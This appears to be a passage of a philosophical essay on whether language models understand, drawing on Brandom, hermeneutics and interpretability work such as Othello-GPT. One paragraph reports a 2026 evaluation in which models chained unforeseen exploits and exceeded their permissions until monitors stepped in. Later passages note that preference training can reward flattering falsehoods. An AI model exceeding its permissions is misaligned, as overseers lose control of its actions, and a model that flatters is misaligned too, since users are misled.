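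Brandom's parrot is nearly the opposite of a language model, though critics have called these models "stochastic parrots". A model trained only on text can't respond to red things, since it never encounters any, but it has the network of connections the parrot lacks. It will tell you that scarlet things are red and that nothing is red and green all over, and it will usually object if you say otherwise. If grasping a concept just means being able to make these moves, language models grasp many concepts.

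A defender of the strict view has to say that making the moves is not enough, and Brandom's wording allows this. He says the parrot doesn't *treat* one claim as incompatible with another. Someone could argue that a language model doesn't either, and that it only produces the sentences that people who do treat claims this way would produce.

### Fenoglio's three conditions

Fenoglio argues in Brandom's terms that today's models have no place in the practice of giving reasons. Fenoglio says that when a person talks to a model, the person does all the scorekeeping, and that three conditions make the exchange *asymmetric*.

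One is that only the receiver enforces correctness. If a model tells a student that 30,031 is 59 × 509, the student judges whether that is right, by standards that come from human practice. Another is that only human beings are accountable. If a company acts on a model's bad advice, the company is held responsible. Finally, an output has standing only if people take it up. An output that nobody reads has no standing, and one that somebody reads and rejects counts as a rejected move only because that person rejected it.

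Fenoglio thinks that a more fluent model only makes these conditions easier to forget. Fenoglio discusses a July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation reached a benchmark goal by chaining exploits nobody had foreseen, and went beyond what they were permitted to do before human monitors intervened. The models had acted outside human control, but people had set the goal and configured the permissions, and people had to answer for the breach.

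The accountability condition describes how things stand most convincingly. The other two don't distinguish machines from people as clearly. A letter that nobody opens doesn't change anyone's score, even if a person wrote it. And when a human teacher corrects a student, the student still has to judge whether the teacher is right. Fenoglio would answer that the teacher, unlike the model, has made a commitment of her own, but the conditions were supposed to establish that difference.

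Much therefore depends on what it takes to make a commitment. To pass Fenoglio's positional test, you must take part in a practice of mutual assessment, in which others can challenge and sanction you, and you bear the consequences when they withdraw your entitlements. A police officer's authority to arrest people is positional in this sense. An impostor could carry out a flawless arrest, so even watching someone make fifty arrests wouldn't tell you whether they were an officer. You would have to ask the police force. For the same reason, Fenoglio thinks that no behavioural evidence can show that a model has made a commitment, including higher test scores and the model's accurate reports on its own internal states.

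### Simulated assertion

Language models already do many of the things in Ben's table. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, grants that they offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when someone prompts them to. Sambrotta still calls their outputs "simulations of assertion", or "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of an assertion but commit nobody to anything.

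Sambrotta also considers more generous descriptions. One is that a chatbot asserts things by proxy, as a spokesperson does for a minister. Sambrotta replies that in a typical conversation nobody can identify the person it speaks for. That reply is less convincing for an airline's chatbot that quotes the refund policy, because it seems to speak for the airline. Another is that models make *proto-assertions*, like a small child who has begun to learn what follows from what. Sambrotta rejects this too, because the child has an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, whereas a model responds to different norms, about which tokens tend to occur together. Sambrotta prefers to describe the exchange as make-believe, in which we treat the output as a prop and pretend that someone asserted it.

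The reply about the child depends on a claim about what goes on inside the model. Sambrotta says that behaviour can't show that a system has entered the space of reasons, and then argues that training puts only statistical patterns into the system. But that comes close to the redescription fallacy, since a network might predict text well by keeping track of which claims conflict. Interpretability researchers could look for this kind of tracking, and if they found it, Sambrotta would have to give up this reply or fall back on a purely positional argument like Fenoglio's.

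### Inferentialists on the other side

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory fits language models well. One reason is that language models learn from their training text what inferentialists call *material inferences*, such as "I have twenty dollars, so I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback." People accept this inference, though a logician would call it invalid as it stands because it leaves out the premise that there is a bookshop within reach. Brandom takes such everyday inferences as basic. Another reason is that inferentialists explain much of what words refer to by their links to earlier words. Arai and Tsugawa found that when BERT, an early language model, processed the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", it linked "it" strongly to "that" and "pig".

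The theory also lets them say that a model's sentences mean something without first deciding whether the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that appealing to the roles of concepts doesn't make up for their absence.

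Arai and Tsugawa's boldest suggestion is that training already includes the sanctions that Brandom's account calls for. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. It learns by minimising

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, y₁ is the reply people preferred, and y₂ is the other reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is an average over many comparisons. The loss L shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa treat a low rating as a sanction, and they think this process establishes correctness between people and models.

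This "score" differs from Ana's because it is one number for one reply, and it doesn't show what the model is now committed to or what it would have to withdraw if someone proved it wrong. The formula also doesn't include *why* people preferred a reply, so a flattering false reply can score higher than an unwelcome true one. And giving and withholding rewards isn't enough to bring a learner into the space of reasons, since a trainer can do the same with Brandom's parrot by giving it a nut for every correct "red", and the parrot remains outside that space.

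Arai and Tsugawa disagree with Fenoglio most directly about models that rate one another's replies, a method developers also use in training. They describe this as a space of discourse with no humans in it. Fenoglio thinks an exchange that no person takes up is only signal processing. People set up the arrangement, which counts in Fenoglio's favour. But people also learn their norms from others, and their arguments still have standing when those who taught them are no longer listening.

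Even if inferentialism is a good theory of what a model's sentences mean, the model may not understand them. Arai and Tsugawa leave open what grounds there could be for counting a language model as a rational, sapient being. They also concede a mismatch between Brandom's theory, which deals with whole claims that a speaker either makes or doesn't, and a neural network, which computes with continuous values.

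Some philosophers argue that meaning doesn't involve norms, since facts about meaning can't guide anyone's use of words. Hlobil, in *Anti-Normativism Evaluated* (2015), replies that they overlook norms that apply to what you say because others can assess it, whether or not the norms guided you. Beckmann and Queloz take this to mean that a concept-user need only be open to assessment by others, and they think that language models plausibly meet this weaker condition both in training and in use.

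They probably do, but so does the parrot when it says "red" in front of a lime and we tell it that it's wrong. Openness to assessment may be enough for a response to count as a mistake, but it can't be enough for understanding, and Beckmann and Queloz also require the right internal organisation. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020) adds that anyone who appeals to assessment must explain what makes the assessment appropriate. Without that explanation, the norm seems to come from the assessors' attitudes rather than from the meaning of the word.

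### An agent that takes things back

A hypothetical AI agent checks prescriptions in a hospital pharmacy. It records every claim it makes about a drug and compares each new claim with the old ones. When a pharmacist shows it a conflict, it withdraws the faulty claim and whatever depended on it, and notifies everyone who relied on them. The hospital lets the agent approve routine prescriptions, takes that permission away after a serious mistake, and restores it after a good month. The agent also challenges doctors, who have to answer before a prescription goes through.

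Others can challenge and sanction this agent, and it can assess them in turn. It loses entitlements when it is wrong. On paper, it fully meets Fenoglio's criterion.

One candidate is that the agent has nothing to lose. A pharmacist who approves a fatal dose may lose her licence and sleep badly, while the agent just stops approving prescriptions. But losing a star in Brandom's game doesn't require suffering. Other people simply stop taking your word, which is what happens to the agent. If we insist that the loss must *matter* to the agent, we are asking whether it has interests or feelings. That may be a good question, and evidence about the agent's inner workings would be relevant to it, but it isn't a question about the agent's position.

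It is also unclear who holds the commitments. If the hospital replaces the model but keeps the records, does the new model owe anyone an explanation for last week's mistake? People solve a similar problem with offices and companies. A new finance minister inherits the debts the previous one took on in office, and a contract can bind a company even if nobody now working there has read it. A hospital could decide that the commitments belong to the role of prescription checker, whichever model fills it.

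Recognition is the candidate that best fits Fenoglio's argument. Fenoglio describes so-called agentic AI as delegated human agency, in which people set the objectives and answer for the results. As long as everyone treats the agent's claims as the hospital's, the agent has made no claims of its own. But people could decide to grant it recognition. A law could make the agent answerable in its own name, as companies already are, perhaps with a fund to pay for its mistakes. Fenoglio's argument doesn't exclude this, since it rules out only that a machine could cross the line "from its own side".

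Suppose such a law takes effect on a Monday. If understanding is a status that a practice confers, then the agent might not have understood drug interactions on Sunday and might understand them on Monday, even though it handles every prescription exactly as before. The right to approve prescriptions can change overnight like this, but it would be odd to say that understanding can. It would also be odd to say that denying someone a status removes their understanding. If a court refuses to hear a child's testimony, the ruling doesn't affect how well the child understood what she saw.

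Brandom has a partial answer, because he distinguishes what people take someone to be committed or entitled to from what that person really is committed or entitled to. So the court may have been wrong about the child, and the hospital may be wrong about the agent. But the natural explanation of the court's mistake would be that the child has the ability to follow questions, draw conclusions and correct herself. A law that made a parrot answerable for its claims would fail because the parrot lacks these abilities and so couldn't take up the position the law gave it.

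### A criterion that no evidence can meet

Critics can object that if no performance could show that a model meets Fenoglio's criterion, the criterion explains nothing and merely protects a verdict Fenoglio had already reached. Fenoglio anticipates this objection and says that the criterion excludes such evidence "by design rather than by evasion". On Fenoglio's reading, Wittgenstein's remarks on rules establish that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status, so it would be a mistake to expect a benchmark to detect that status.

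The reply is fair up to a point. Fenoglio excludes behavioural evidence, not all evidence, and we can find out whether a hospital holds an agent to its word much as we can find out whether someone is a police officer. The idea of entitlement also has practical uses. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) draws on Brandom to measure how far a model's text overstates what its backing supports, because readers will go on to use the overstated claim as a premise. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, turns to commitment and accountability because a model can refer to something successfully and still say false things about it. Fenoglio likewise describes made-up facts, or "hallucinations", as fluent text without entitlement, and concludes that someone has to check what models write, however good they get.

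But we also use "understands" to explain what people do. Ana caught Ben's mistake because she understood what "prime" means. Her standing among other speakers doesn't explain how she caught it, just as a badge doesn't explain how an officer knows when an arrest is lawful. The impostor may know the law of arrest better than most officers. If understanding is purely a matter of standing, we need another word for what Ana and the impostor have, and many people who asked whether the machine understands wanted to know whether it has that too.

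Fenoglio's appeal to rules also supports less than it seems to. If no fact about an isolated system determines what it is committed to, the same is true of an isolated human. On this view, we escape the problem because we live among people who correct us. The pharmacy agent works among such people all day, so the argument shows at most that we couldn't settle whether the agent belongs to the practice by studying it alone. It doesn't show that the agent must remain outside the practice.

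## Hermeneutic accounts of understanding and interpretation

Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. It began as advice on how to read the Bible, the law and the Greek and Latin classics, and the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834) extended it to everything people say or write. Like Wittgenstein and Brandom, later hermeneutic philosophers think understanding belongs to a shared human life, but their usual example is a reader with a difficult text. They have argued for more than a century about whether we can learn what something human means from a causal explanation of it. That dispute bears on what we could learn about a chatbot's answer from a circuit diagram.

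### Explaining a flood and understanding a family

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that the natural sciences *explain* events by their causes, while the human sciences *understand* people. A hydrologist explains a flood by the rainfall and the shape of the valley. A historian who wants to know why one family refused to leave the valley has to work out what the house meant to them. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes how Dilthey thought this was possible. People put their experience into things such as letters, buildings and laws, and a later reader can relive some of that experience because they share a historical culture with the people who made them.

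A language model doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast, because its network does arithmetic, which we can explain by causes, but its sentences are made from the expressions of human lives. If a model writes "I remember the flood", a follower of Dilthey who looked for the experience behind the sentence might find only the experiences of the people who wrote the training text.

The contrast is also hard to apply to people. A fever can explain why someone wrote a confused letter, and historians often cite such causes. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects that nobody can simply decree that explanation has no place in the social sciences. The harder problem is to say what place explanation has there.

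### Reading an ambiguous letter

Suppose you find this letter from 1840 in an attic:

> Dear Mother, The house is quiet since you left. I have given Father's boots to Daniel, who needs them more. You will be glad to hear that the river has gone down. Do not come back on my account. Your obedient son, Edmund

At first, "Do not come back on my account" sounds bitter, like the end of a quarrel, which makes giving away the boots look like spite. But a quarrel doesn't seem to explain the mention of the river. Perhaps the river flooded and Edmund's mother went to stay with relatives. Daniel may then need the boots because he lost his own, and Edmund may be telling his mother not to hurry home to look after him.

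The line about the river changed your idea of the whole letter, which then changed how you interpreted the boots. In this *hermeneutic circle*, you need some idea of the whole to interpret the parts, but you can get that idea only from the parts. The circle does no harm here because you began with a guess and could find out that it fitted badly.

Now suppose a friend still thinks Edmund is bitter. Your friend accepts that there was a flood but thinks it gave the mother an excuse to go, and reads "You will be glad to hear" as sarcasm. You point to "who needs them more" as a sign of kindness, and your friend hears a reproach. A parish record of the flood won't help, since your friend never denied it. As the philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), whatever you offer in support of your reading is another reading, so you can convince your friend only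 if at some point you both understand the language in the same way.

### Gadamer on tradition and horizons

Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that every reader belongs to a tradition, which supplies the language, questions and expectations that the reader starts from. He called these expectations *prejudices*, in the old sense of judgments people make before they have examined everything, and he rejected the ideal of reading without them. A reader without any prejudices could make no sense of Edmund's letter, but some prejudices mislead. For example, a modern reader may hear coldness in "your obedient son", which was ordinary politeness in 1840.

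Gadamer used *horizon* to mean everything a person can see from where they stand. He thought understanding joins two horizons, the reader's and the one the text opens up. You can't become someone living in 1840, and you would misread Edmund if you treated him as a contemporary with odd manners. You might begin by asking whether he was angry, find that the question doesn't fit, and then ask how a son could express tenderness in such formal language. You would then have learned something about formality as well as about Edmund. Gadamer called this a *fusion of horizons* and thought it was never complete.

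Gadamer was less clear about what makes one fusion of horizons better than another. Larrauri Pertierra, in *Gadamer's Historically Effected and Effective Consciousness*, argues that Gadamer leaves us uncertain how to tell when an interpretation has made progress.

### Taylor's argument against brute data

Taylor was writing against social scientists who hoped to avoid such disputes by starting from *brute data*, meaning data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. Some actions seem to provide such data. For example, a committee member who raises a hand at the right moment has voted, and a clerk can count the vote.

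Taylor accepts the count but argues that raising a hand is a vote only if the members treat the total as deciding something and distinguish a free choice from a forced one. Negotiating similarly requires the idea of separate parties who bargain for themselves. Taylor says that the traditional Japanese village, in his simplified description, had no place for this idea because its members aimed at unanimity. So these practices consist partly of what they mean to the participants, and any account of those meanings is an interpretation that others can dispute.

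Taylor makes a similar point about feelings. To explain shame, you have to mention shameful situations and the wish to hide. But hiding out of shame differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, and you can't explain the difference without mentioning shame. An outsider has to learn these ideas together, by sharing some of the life in which people use them. He concludes that we can't check our readings of human matters against data free of interpretation.

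This doesn't mean whatever a community agrees on is right. Taylor distinguishes shared meanings from shared opinions, and he thinks the most bitter conflicts, such as the American Civil War, require shared meanings because each side has to understand what the other is rejecting. Ana and Tom may likewise share a concept of understanding but disagree about whether the model understands.

Taylor admits that, on his view, the right reply to someone who can't see the point of a reading may be that they lack insight, or even that they need to change how they live. He says the better position is the one that lets you understand both your own view and your opponent's, while your opponent can't do the same. But he admits that this will convince only people who already hold the better position. It wouldn't help Ana and Tom, since Tom can say that fluent writing has fooled Ana, and Ana can say that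 Tom is protecting a flattering idea of human beings.

Taylor also claimed that no one can turn this insight into formal rules, and he contrasted it with computer models of intelligence, which apply explicit procedures to machine-readable input. Language models cast doubt on that claim. They also work by an explicit procedure, yet a current model can suggest both the flood reading of Edmund's letter and your friend's bitter reading. Taylor could reply that the insight comes from the people who wrote the model's training text. But that would still mean a formal procedure can carry insight that no one knew how to write down as rules.

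### Are circuit diagrams neutral evidence?

A researcher might try to settle Ana and Tom's argument with a circuit diagram showing how the model processed 30,031. The recorded numbers behind the diagram are about as close to brute data as science gets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can also repeat their experiments on a network perfectly.

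However, making the diagram also requires assumptions and choices. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses this method already assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The right level of detail also depends on the researcher's purpose, since guaranteeing that a system is safe may require a much finer explanation than steering it.

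A circuit diagram is still less disputable than Edmund's tone. Astronomers rely on theory too, and we don't conclude that a planet's orbit is a matter of sensibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a structure which an explanation can get right or wrong. An explanation implies some activity sᵢ at layer i, which can be compared with the actual activity xᵢ. It is faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer for the inputs in question. An explanation that reaches the right output by the wrong steps fails this test. Someone has to decide how to measure closeness, but after that a critic can run the test without sharing the researcher's intuitions. You have no comparable way to convince your friend, because nobody can rerun Edmund's spring without the flood.

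Taylor's argument gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Interpretation, in his sense, deals with meaning *for a subject*. Snow crystals have patterns that don't express anything. A sceptic who uses Taylor against circuit diagrams therefore has to decide whether anything means something to the network. If nothing does, the network is an object for natural science, and Taylor has given no special reason to distrust the diagram. If something does, the sceptic has already granted much of what Ana believes.

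The argument is stronger against the inference from the diagram to the claim that the model understands. Suppose the diagram shows that the model factorised 30,031 and compared the factors with the student's list. Whether this amounts to understanding the objection depends on what "understanding" means, and people learn that word, like "shame", as part of a shared way of life. Beckmann and Queloz take it to mean a grasp of connections. They have good reasons, but this is still an interpretation. The researcher has strong evidence of what happened in the network, but the diagram alone does not show that the model understands.

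### Does a language model stand in a tradition?

Pinell (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Speak Our Language?*, uses Gadamer to argue that language models have not acquired natural language. According to Razeghi, Pinell identifies four features of human language that the models lack: grounding in a world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. The argument draws on Gadamer's view that language is more than a tool for passing on thoughts. *Gadamer's Concept of Language* explains that we live in a world that language has already shaped before we learn to talk. Durt used the example of a child learning the word "cat" to make a similar point, that a model trained on text gets the words without the life in which people use them.

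The claim that models lack genuine understanding can't support the conclusion that they don't understand, because that is the question in dispute. The conclusion has to rest on the other three features.

Tradition looks like the weakest of them, since a model's training text contains much of the written tradition. Pinell could answer that a library does too, and that standing in a tradition means caring about its questions and being able to carry it on or reject it. This answer fits Ambord's (2022) emphasis in *The Hermeneutics of Tradition* that, for Gadamer, we engage with a tradition by choice and at some risk, and it is hard to say what a model risks.

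A model may still have something like a horizon. In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) calls the statistical pattern of a model's training text a "distorted analogue" of one. Zaghouani cites a study in which Naous and colleagues asked models to complete Arabic sentences about food, drink and people's names. The models, even those built for Arabic, favoured Western answers. So they answer from a particular standpoint, which users may not notice. But Gadamer's reader can come away from a text with a changed horizon, whereas a model's weights usually stay the same throughout a conversation. The conversation changes only what the model calculates from the text in front of it.

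*On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* argues that language models operate within the one world that people share rather than creating worlds of their own, although this doesn't give them human agency. If so, whether a system has a world may depend partly on how it is involved in ours. Pinell's argument is strongest for a model that has only processed text, and weaker for a system like the imaginary pharmacy agent, which has to deal with what happens after it approves a prescription.

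### Evaluating models as interpreters

Several researchers have recently applied hermeneutics to language models without asking whether the models meet Pinell's conditions. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) describe generative AI systems as "context machines" that interpret, though not in the way people do. They compare the hermeneutic circle with attention, the mechanism by which a network revises the numbers for one token based on other tokens.

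This claim about the model itself is only partly right. In the models behind most chatbots, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When such a model reaches "river" in Edmund's letter, it can't revise what it calculated for "boots". It can combine the two later, or process the letter again by copying it out in its intermediate steps. But even a perfect match wouldn't show much about understanding, because a spreadsheet with circular formulas also adjusts its parts and its total to each other.

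Kommers and colleagues mostly propose changes to testing. Because meaning depends on context and several readings can be legitimate, they want evaluators to repeat their tests, involve people and examine the cultural setting as well as the output. For Edmund's letter, a good test might check whether a model keeps both readings open, rather than score one reading as correct. Someone could accept all these proposals and still think that models understand nothing.

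Razeghi states that the proposal in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* concerns how people should use models. Razeghi treats model outputs as candidate readings, to be judged by, for example, whether they fit the parts of a text to the whole and let users trace the evidence. The proposal also reserves the word "understanding" for human interpreters who have a place in history and can answer for what they say. Because Razeghi adopts this restriction at the start, the proposal can't count as evidence that models don't understand, though the restriction may be a sensible rule for a court or a school. Zaghouani similarly treats models as instruments whose distortions researchers should measure, for instance by comparing a model's answers about values with those of people surveyed in the relevant country. *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR* (2026) says that models lack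 understanding in the human sense, but the method it introduces is for judging the meaning of their summaries.

Dörpinghaus and Tiemann come closer to testing the models by asking four of them to interpret religious, philosophical, poetic and conversational texts. The results were not reproducible and varied a great deal with the prompt, the model and the language. They infer from this that models have no coherent strategy for interpretation. This counts against those four models, though newer ones may be more consistent. It isn't conclusive even for the four, because human readers also give different readings on different days, and one strategy can produce different readings when the question changes.

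### Habermas's objection and Gadamer's reply

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Gadamer trusted tradition too much. People can agree because of force or deception they don't recognise. Habermas called this *systematically distorted communication*. Suppose Edmund's whole family said his mother left because of the flood, when she had left because of her husband's violence and nobody dared to say so. A reader who carefully learned to see things as the family did would learn only the cover story.

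Habermas concluded that interpreters sometimes need an explanation from outside the conversation. His model was psychoanalysis, in which the analyst explains a symptom by something the patient has repressed and may eventually recognise. For a whole society, he wanted a theory of how power and work shape what people can say. He considered an agreement genuine if people could accept it in a discussion free from coercion.

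Gadamer replied that critics can't stand outside tradition either, since a theory of power is also shaped by history and prejudice. Accepting authority isn't always giving in to force, he argued, because we may follow a doctor's advice when we recognise that she knows more than we do. And a patient asks an analyst for help, whereas nobody has asked the social critic to treat fellow citizens as patients. These are good reasons for critics to be modest, but they don't excuse the family, since a neighbour who suspected the truth would have been right despite having prejudices too.

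People's agreement about a chatbot could be distorted in a similar way. Companies have a commercial interest in making customers feel understood, and training on people's ratings can serve that interest. If millions of people agreed that a chatbot understood them, a follower of Habermas would want to know how far the training had produced that agreement. Interpretability researchers might find, for example, that the model's sympathetic replies depended mainly on a feature for what the user wanted to hear. This would be an outside explanation of the kind Habermas wanted. He would also have reason to ask who had paid for the research, and to let the public discuss the results. But such evidence wouldn't make the chatbot a partner in that discussion. Monti, who works from Habermas's discourse ethics, thinks methods for explaining AI systems could ease only some of the worry about chatbots' one-sided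 influence on people, because chatbots would still lack the orientation towards mutual understanding that discourse ethics requires.

Gadamer would probably have treated the same finding as something else to interpret. He could ask why the researchers looked for that feature and what they assumed when they labelled it. These questions are useful, but his approach offers less guidance when the finding contradicts something everyone in the conversation takes for granted.

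### Ricoeur on explanation as a stage of understanding

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005) tried to accommodate both sides by treating explanation as a stage within understanding. He argued that a text, once written, becomes independent of its author's intentions and of the situation it came from. Readers can then analyse its structure much as they would study an object, before returning to its meaning and applying it to their own lives.

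You could notice, without any theory about Edmund's feelings, that nearly every sentence in his letter mentions something that has gone: his mother, the boots, the floodwater. When you reread "Do not come back on my account", you may hear loneliness where you had heard only bitterness or reassurance. You needed a first reading to know the letter was worth analysing, and the analysis then gave you a better reading.

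A follower of Ricoeur could start with Ana's impression that the model understood Euclid's proof, then test it against a circuit diagram. If the diagram showed that the model had merely retrieved a stock reply, Ana would have to give up her reading. This seems more useful than asking whether the conversation or the mechanism should settle the question, because both can be used to correct mistakes.

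Ricoeur, however, was thinking of explaining the structure of a text, whereas a circuit diagram explains part of the process that produced the text. Studying a circuit is therefore more like studying Edmund's brain than studying his letter. If a text's meaning is independent of its author, we may learn little from a circuit about what the model's proof *means*, but we may still learn a good deal about whether the model understood it.

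## What evidence from inside language models shows about understanding

Much of the case for looking inside a system rests on Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. English has a limited number of words, so the list is enormous but finite. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you answer, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth.

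Block imagined a machine that has a sensible reply to anything you might type. He still thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

By one rough estimate, the list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. That is a good reason to think no real language model works this way. But the list's size doesn't weaken Block's argument against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a definition fails if we can even conceive of something that fits it and isn't intelligent.

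A follower of Wittgenstein might say that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, because we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replies with the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop calling Jones a genius, but we haven't changed the meaning of "genius".

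*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But as Block describes the machine, few differences in its behaviour could show this. The machine runs out of replies after an hour, but the programmers could prepare it for a longer test, and no human being could keep talking for five hundred years either.

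Block concluded only that at least one kind of process rules out intelligence, though people sometimes take the conclusion more broadly. It leaves room for intelligent beings that work in different ways, and Block thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians stupid because their minds were organised differently from ours. Block also admitted having no good account of the "richness" that the machine lacks. So the example gives us a reason to look inside a language model, but it doesn't identify what we should look for.

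### From inner structure to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to say what to look for. Their argument comes to this:

1. To understand something is to grasp the connections that hold it together.
2. A system grasps connections if it has internal structures that bring different cases under one representation or rule, and if it uses those structures to produce what it says.
3. Language models have and use such structures.
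4. Therefore language models understand, to the extent that they have and use them.

The first premise has wide support among philosophers who study understanding. It explains why someone could memorise every sentence in a physics textbook and still not understand physics. The third premise has to be tested by experiment.

The second premise connects the two, and no experiment establishes it. Researchers can find a structure in a network and show what happens when they change it, but these methods can't show that having the structure amounts to *grasping* anything. Someone who thinks that only a participant in a shared practice can grasp a proof may accept every result below and still reject the conclusion, perhaps by repeating Ryle's charge of a category mistake.

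We expect a person who understands something to cope with new cases and to say what would happen if things were different. An internal structure that unifies many cases would explain both abilities, which is a reason to count having such a structure as understanding. If we found one in a pupil's brain, it would be odd to say that the pupil's understanding was something further.

One objection to the second premise is that a system can have this kind of structure without seeming to understand anything. A pocket calculator has a compact circuit that handles every sum with one procedure, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Block described a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and so works out what you would type. Its numbers contain a copy of the organisation of your brain, yet Block doubted that the computer was intelligent. Intuitions differ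 more about this machine than about Blockhead, since it does work out its answers. But anyone who shares Block's doubt needs a stronger second premise that specifies the structure's role as well as its shape.

Beckmann and Queloz make the premise easier to defend by dividing understanding into three tiers. Each tier involves a different kind of connection and mechanism, and a system can reach one tier without reaching the next.

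### Concepts and the Golden Gate Bridge

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, means connecting the different forms one thing can take. The standard example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Anthropic reported that the feature responded to discussions of the bridge in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

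The Golden Gate Bridge feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. When the researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The amplification is weaker evidence about what the feature ordinarily does, because the feature never reaches that level in normal use.

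The feature's name also fits only its high activation values. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found these features by training a sparse autoencoder, but Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so an interpretable feature isn't enough to show that a model has learned a concept. Showing that also requires evidence that the model uses the feature.

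Two later studies strengthened the case. In 2025 Tarng and colleagues described an *eye* feature that responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to code that draws an eye. These seem to have nothing in common except eyes. In the same year Anthropic's researchers traced whole chains of features in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model used the same core features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that the parts specific to each language handled only the last step, putting the answer into words.

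Having a concept takes more than sorting things correctly. Brandom's example is a parrot that says "red" at the right moments but doesn't connect being red with being coloured. Beckmann and Queloz think language models do make such connections. When the feature for cats is active in a model, later layers can add the features for mammals and fur. On their account, then, a model's concept of a cat includes some of what follows from being a cat. This is roughly what Brandom asked for, though he would also want the model to be answerable for those connections.

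### Keeping track of an Othello board

The next tier is understanding the state of the world. A model might store the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco as a weight that makes its feature for the bridge activate its feature for the city. That link is fixed after training. Following a changing situation is harder, because the model has to update its representation of the situation as it reads.

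In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied this using the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn the white disc black. A list of past moves therefore shows where the discs are, but finding their current colours requires working out which discs each move changed.

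Othello-GPT, a small language model, learned to produce legal Othello moves from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without being given the rules or any description of a board. It produced legal moves even in games that began with an opening excluded from its training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside your window while you and a friend play Othello and call out your moves. One day the crow starts calling out legal moves. You look at its perch and find seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. You rearrange a few seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

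To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But these probes were fairly powerful small networks, and simpler ones had failed. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that the activity might contain only the list of moves, and that a powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from those moves. In that case the representation of the board would be in the probe, not in the model.

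To test whether the model used the board that the probe had read, the researchers changed the network's activity so that a disc the probe had read as black now read as white, or the reverse. They left the list of moves alone. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the model recorded them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Simple probes trained on "mine" and "yours" could read nearly every square. A simple probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has little capacity to work out the board itself.

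Yuan and Søgaard extended the result in 2025 to larger and more recent models, whose internal boards were very similar. In their own analysis, Beckmann and Queloz drew the directions for the 64 squares on a flat map, and neighbouring squares mostly appeared next to each other. They didn't test whether the model uses this layout, and they note that Li's team had found a weaker version of it in data where it could only be a by-product of the method.

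These experiments refute the general claim that a network trained on sequences of symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. They don't show that a chatbot keeps track of the wider world equally well. An Othello board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and no hidden information. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model could master the rules of Othello without any idea of how physical things behave, because the rules are rather like a grammar, sorting sequences of moves into permitted and forbidden ones.

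### From memorised sums to a method

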